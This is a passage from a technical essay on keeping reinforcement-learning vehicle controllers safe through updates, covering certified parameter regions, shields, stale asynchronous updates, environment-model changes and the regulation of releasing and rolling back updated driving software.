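$$\theta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}(\theta+\eta g,\ \theta_0-\alpha,\ \theta_0+\alpha).$$

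Every version therefore chooses a safe action in every listed state of the old task.

Anisimov and colleagues compared this with ordinary PPO and with *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. The agent learned one lake and then a second one with holes in different places. These are averages over several training runs:

| Lake | Method | Critical states with safe choice, old lake | Safe episodes, old lake | Reward, old lake | Reward, new lake |
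|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, standard | PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4×4, standard | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4×4, standard | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, diagonal | PPO | 49% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, diagonal | EWC | 79% | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, diagonal | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On the small lake, EWC preserved the right choice in 94% of critical states, but the agent still fell into a hole in 40% of episodes, because one wrong choice on its route is enough to make it fall. On the large lake, SafeAdapt's guarantee somewhat reduced the reward on the new task. The guarantee ensures only that the old behaviour stays safe, and the box may contain no policy that reaches the new goal.

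In a second game, the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After training on the new task, the PPO and EWC agents chose safe actions in only 93% of the old task's critical states, but they never reached the other 7%, so all their episodes were safe. The new-task reward was 0.96 for both SafeAdapt and PPO, and 0.86 for EWC.

In this comparison, Anisimov and colleagues tested EWC at only one penalty strength, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more safe behaviour. They report ten runs per setting, but averages of 0.12 and 0.88 on the 8×8 lake look like one and seven successes out of eight.

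### Does a shield hide forgetting?

Anisimov and colleagues object that shields may hide the loss of safe behaviour instead of preventing it. A shielded car can have a perfect safety record while its policy proposes more and more unsafe commands, and the loss becomes visible only when the shield fails or someone removes it. Carr and colleagues saw violations after suddenly switching off a shield, which supports this concern.

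A defender of shields can reply that engineers can easily measure the forgetting by counting the shield's corrections, and can investigate when the number rises. A shield also covers random exploration and works with networks too large for a useful parameter box. SafeAdapt's experiments didn't include a shield, so they don't show which approach works better.

SafeAdapt may also need much of what a shield needs. Its labels cover only one step ahead, and it assumes that every critical state has a safe action. In the shield example, a command can keep the vehicle within the 1.8-metre limit for one step and still take it out of the winning region. Better labels would forbid such commands, and Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving labels from a shield. The two methods then complement each other, because the box keeps the policy safe in the listed states and the shield covers the others.

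### Projection with stale updates

Neither paper on certified regions studies asynchronous training, but we can infer from their theorems how it affects the certificate. The certificate depends only on the parameters, not on how the learner reached them. A gradient that is 50 updates old, or that comes from a policy that has since collapsed, therefore can't invalidate the certified property, provided each update ends by projecting the parameters onto the certified region.

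When workers write to shared parameters without waiting for each other, the certified range has to be enforced after their changes are added. Suppose the range for $k$ is $[0.3,2.1]$ and two workers read $k=1.5$. Each wants to add 0.5, checks that 2.0 is within the range, and sends its change. The shared value becomes 2.5, where the vehicle is unstable. To prevent this, the server has to clip the sum to the range, or each car has to clip its own copy before driving.

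A car may also copy the parameters while the server is writing them, and get some old coordinates and some new ones. If the certified region is a box, this mixture is still inside it, because the limits for one parameter don't depend on the others. A mixture may fall outside a region of another shape. Suppose a region requires $|a+b|\le1$, with $a$ and $b$ each between $-1$ and 1. An old version $(0.8,-0.8)$ and a new version $(-0.8,0.8)$ are both certified, but a car that reads the old $a$ and the new $b$ gets $(0.8,0.8)$, which isn't. The same problem can arise if the server switches between several certified boxes, because a mixture of versions from two boxes may lie in neither.

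Projection would also have prevented the disaster in the scalar example, where stale gradients pushed the gain to 3.40. The range $[0.3,2.1]$ is certifiable with the interval calculation above, using twelve equal pieces on each side of the centreline. Clipping 3.40 to 2.1 gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1.2-2.1)\,x_t=-0.9\,x_t.$$

The loop is stable, but the vehicle swings from side to side. It takes 44 steps to get from 1 metre to within 1 centimetre of the centreline, compared with six at the original gain of 0.8.

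Training also fails to recover if the three cars continue with the same step size and the server clips every update. The gain soon alternates permanently between three versions at 0.3 and three at 2.1, because the cost function is so steep at both ends of the range that each stale gradient moves the gain from one end to the other. Every version is stable, but the fleet keeps driving with the two slowest controllers in the range. The delay therefore still requires a smaller step size, even with projection.

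Switching between these gains during a drive is harmless, but with several state variables, switching between stable controllers can make the error grow. The certificate must then show that every controller in the box keeps the vehicle in the same safe set. SafeAdapt's labels avoid this difficulty if every safe action leads to a state where another safe action is available, regardless of which policy version chooses the action.

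The certificate does not cover observation delay unless the model includes it. If commands take effect one step late, the scalar loop is stable only for gains between 0.2 and 1, so more than half of the certified gains make it unstable.

### What limits SafeAdapt

The theorem requires a finite list of states. An engineer could list the 1.1 million states of the intersection game from the previous section, but not every image that a car's camera might produce. Dividing a continuous road into cells helps only if the proof covers every point in each cell.

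The test checks only the policy's most probable action, which is a problem for cars that are still exploring. In a state with only one safe action, a policy that gives that action 80% probability passes, but a car that samples its actions from the policy chooses an unsafe one 20% of the time. The certificate also covers only the old task. An agent learning the second lake can fall into its holes as often as an agent with no certificate, and a car certified for dry roads has no guarantee of safety on ice.

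The policies in the experiments had two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units. Larger networks are harder to certify, partly because small changes multiply from layer to layer. In a chain of ten weights equal to 1, if each weight can vary by 10%, the output can range from 0.35 to 2.6 times its original value. In real networks, interval bounds also overestimate the range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of deep networks may be left with almost no room to change. In their photograph experiments, they certified and retrained only the classifier at the end of a pretrained network.

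### When the environment changes

A proof can also become outdated while the policy stays the same, if the vehicle or the road no longer matches the model. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes how to restore safety without retraining everything when new obstacles invalidate a barrier certificate.

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) prepare for such changes in advance. A *verification-preserving model update* changes the environment model, the rules for safe commands and the proof together, so the new model has a complete proof. One update replaces an unknown braking strength with a measured value. Others add a disturbance to the motion or turn a fixed obstacle into a moving one, and adjust the rules to match.

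The vehicle starts with a set of possible models. At each step it may use only commands that are safe under every model in the set, and it discards any model that contradicts what it observes. Suppose the vehicle has limited steering and doesn't know whether the road is dry or icy, and that ice halves the effect of its steering. If wind can push it up to 0.1 metres per step, its safe region reaches 1 metre from the centreline on a dry road but only 0.25 metres on ice.

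A steering command of 0.3 moves the vehicle between 0.2 and 0.4 metres from the centreline on a dry road, and between 0.05 and 0.25 metres on an icy one. The command is safe under both models. If the vehicle ends up at 0.3 metres, the controller can rule out ice and use the full safe region from then on. If it ends up at 0.22 metres, both models remain possible. Fulton and Platzer's method can deliberately choose informative commands like this one, which removes unnecessary restrictions sooner.

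The theorem guarantees safety if one model in the original set is accurate and there is always a command that is safe under every remaining model. If the ice reduces steering to a quarter of normal and no model allows for that, the guarantee no longer holds.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method in simulated adaptive cruise control, where an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration relative to the car in front. Over 1,000 training episodes, it had no safety violations and avoided 204 crashes that occurred with their earlier method, Justified Speculative Control. The simulation used simplified, discretised models, and they translated the run-time checks into the simulator's code by hand, so the proof doesn't cover all the code that ran.

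The safe-command rules, like a shield, remain valid through any number of policy updates. But when one car in a learning fleet discards a model, the other cars should not automatically discard it too. A car on a dry motorway can correctly rule out ice for itself, while another car crossing a mountain pass still needs the icy model.

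## What must be shown before an updated controller is put into service?

Engineers can freeze a policy after training and release it as a fixed software version, or they can let it keep learning in vehicles in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a frozen system *learned AI* and one that keeps adapting *learning AI*. Its AI safety roadmap lists separating the two as a guiding principle (FAA, 2024). Asynchronous training can be used for either. For example, a fleet can train asynchronously for months and produce one frozen network, which a regulator would treat as learned AI.

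Developers' documents suggest that road vehicles run frozen versions of their software. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, said in its 2017 safety report that it tests changed software in simulation, on a closed course and on a small scale on public roads before sending it to the whole fleet. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, also treats updates as sent by the manufacturer to vehicles already on the road. The robot arms in the earlier experiments learned on real hardware, but in research sessions, not in commercial service.

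Freezing a released controller makes the data it collects increasingly stale for training. The invented fleet from the earlier sections updates its policy every 2.5 seconds, or 34,560 times a day. If its cars receive a new version once a month, the policy that collects the driving data is about a million updates behind the learner by the end of the month. Some of the language models described earlier collapsed when their data were at most 31 updates old. A learner that depends on data from released cars therefore has to update far more slowly or do most of its training in simulation.

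### Rules for road vehicles

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates and has been in force since January 2021. To get type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle design, a manufacturer needs an audited system for managing updates. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, a software company's guide, the manufacturer must be able to prove at any time which version runs on which vehicle type and whether an update affects the approval. According to Zastrow, if an update does affect the approval, the authority has to extend it or grant a new one.

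This works for frozen policies. If every car learned on its own, two cars of the same type would soon run different software, and the manufacturer could no longer identify a single software version for that type. The regulation covers how software is managed and identified, so new weights go through the same process whether they were trained with fresh or stale gradients.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted rules for automated driving itself in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The US, China and Canada voted for Regulation No. 26, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Regulation No. 185 will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six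 months of 30 July 2026, according to the notice from the United Nations (2026).

For the global technical regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists four kinds of evidence:

- a safety management system,
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads,
- a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can drive safely,
- monitoring and reporting after release.

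How these rules should treat updates is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds", "software parameter adaptation" and end-to-end AI among the topics for a second phase of work, with draft proposals due by January 2029. The group's mandate calls for performance-based and technology-neutral rules, so the rules are unlikely to prescribe a training method. A limit on observation delay would fit that mandate, because delay affects how the car performs.

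*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gave the EU its own rules for driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The Commission has since amended them. Under the 2022 text, the manufacturer must keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk throughout its life, meaning no more risk than a comparable vehicle with a human driver. The manufacturer must also have processes for dealing with worn sensors and new traffic scenarios, and must handle updates under Regulation No. 156. Each recorded event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, must be traceable to the software version that was running. The performance requirements limit, for example, how hard the car brakes when it pulls itself out of traffic, but they don't limit the time between camera image and steering movement, so the manufacturer has to justify its own delay limit in the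 safety documentation.

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that possible chapters include verification, continuous safety monitoring and "post-deployment enhancement", and that the comment period runs until July 2027.

Engineering standards give some of the detail. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, ISO 21448 with hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 with AI in road vehicles. A UN working group on AI has linked 23 risks to ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The risks include *distribution shift*, when the data in use differ from the training data, and *concept drift*, when the world changes after training. Policy lag also causes a distribution shift during training, but the summary's examples concern the finished system. For updates,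 *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest standard to Regulation No. 156.

### Aviation and the EU AI Act

Aviation regulators are more cautious about learning in operation. The FAA warns in its roadmap that learning AI systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken "their original safety profile", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The blogger flyingforaliving writes in *Static vs. Dynamic* that the FAA expects safety assurance for such systems to remain exploratory for more than three years. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train before approval. It excludes both learning in operation and reinforcement learning, so even a frozen policy of the kind discussed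 here would fall outside the guidance.

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 43 exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A certified parameter region would be a precise description of such changes, but the Act doesn't require one or prescribe how the learner should handle delay. A collapse caused by stale data is very unlikely to be among the changes a provider described in advance.

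This provision mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The Act leaves them to their own safety laws and requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. In the 2024 text, machinery was on a different list, so the high-risk duties applied directly to a robot whose AI had a safety function and needed outside assessment. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also made other changes, so a robot maker has to check the current list.

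### One update, from candidate to rollback

Suppose the invented fleet's learner has reached version 50,000 and the cars on the road run version 40,000. The following process is one way to meet the rules above, though none of them prescribes all of it.

To freeze the controller, the engineers stop all writes to its parameters before copying them, because a copy made while workers are writing can mix two versions. They then build the exact package that the cars will run, including any compression of the network. They test only this package, and results for the uncompressed network or another version don't count as evidence for it.

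The manufacturer classifies the change by checking whether it affects the approval. A new steering policy very probably does, in which case the authority has to extend the approval or grant a new one before release. The package also gets a software identification number. UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* explains that this number should be unique for each software version in each vehicle type.

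The engineers gather evidence by verifying what they can and driving the candidate in simulation, on a track and on roads. They measure its computing time on the car's own computer, because the proof and the shield both assume a maximum delay. They may also run it in *shadow mode*, where it computes commands while the old policy drives. Shadow mode is safe, but it tests the candidate only in situations that the old policy gets into, and the delay tests by Kim and colleagues showed how much this can miss.

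*Staged release.* Suppose version 40,000 has one serious incident per 100,000 km and the candidate, unknown to the engineers, has two. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, they need about 150,000 km without an incident. Cars that drive 200 km a day get there at very different speeds:

| Cars with the new version | Days to 150,000 km | Expected incidents per day at the bad rate |
|---|---|---|
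| 20 | 37.5 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 3.75 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 8 |

A small first stage limits the harm done each day that a problem goes unnoticed, but it takes over a month. The test also often rejects good versions. One exactly as safe as version 40,000 has a 78% chance of at least one incident in that distance, which is enough to fail.

Engineers therefore need signals that occur more often than crashes, such as near misses or corrections by the shield. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested two such indicators on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen normal drive 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both are useful for comparing two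 versions of a controller over many drives, but normal drives are so much more common than crashes that most individual alarms would be false.

*Rollback.* UL notes that if an update fails or is interrupted, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state. A policy that installs correctly but drives badly is a different kind of failure, so the engineers need their own criteria for withdrawing it, preferably written before the release. The car should switch back while parked, since switching between two stable controllers during a drive can destabilise it. If the update changed the shield or the delay limit, the rollback must restore those too.

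Returning the cars to version 40,000 leaves the learner unchanged. If the learner continues from version 50,000, the next candidate may inherit the fault. Its new driving data will also come from version 40,000, so the policy lag jumps by 10,000 updates just when engineers most want reliable training. Restarting the learner from version 40,000 removes both problems but loses 10,000 updates of progress. The engineers also have to decide what to do with the data from the withdrawn version's drives. This data is probably the best record of what went wrong, but the learner can reweight it only if the cars recorded the action probabilities.

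### Should a controller learn in service?

The case for learning in service is that a frozen policy also becomes outdated as roads and vehicles change, and the UN group lists this concept drift among its risks. Honari and colleagues likewise hold that real-time robotics needs asynchronous learning. The EU AI Act allows systems that learn in service, provided that the changes stay within limits assessed beforehand.

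The Netherlands has made a related proposal in the UN's AI group. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as an audited management system for AI that would cover data, validation, change control and monitoring, and remove the need to re-approve model updates. This would shorten the wait between versions. A manufacturer could use the same system to release frozen versions every week, so the proposal does not necessarily support cars that change their own weights.

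The FAA's warning about degraded safety is the clearest statement of the case against learning in service, and contributions to the UN's AI group add practical reasons. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summaries, Canada cites *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones, and the UK cites poor change management. In the group on automated driving, Japan is concerned that end-to-end systems, which use one AI model for the whole driving task, make it hard to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident. Learning in service would make this even harder, because investigators would need the weights from the moment of the crash, and a car that updates every few seconds may already have overwritten them.

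The case against updating a controller during operation is stronger for cars at present. Concept drift is a good reason to update often, but most changes on the road, such as new signs or new types of vehicle, are slow enough to handle with a tested release. A car has to respond to ice within seconds, but gradient updates are a poor way to do this because the car would have to slide around to collect the data. Fulton and Platzer's method suits ice better because it adapts the permitted commands and can leave the policy's weights frozen.
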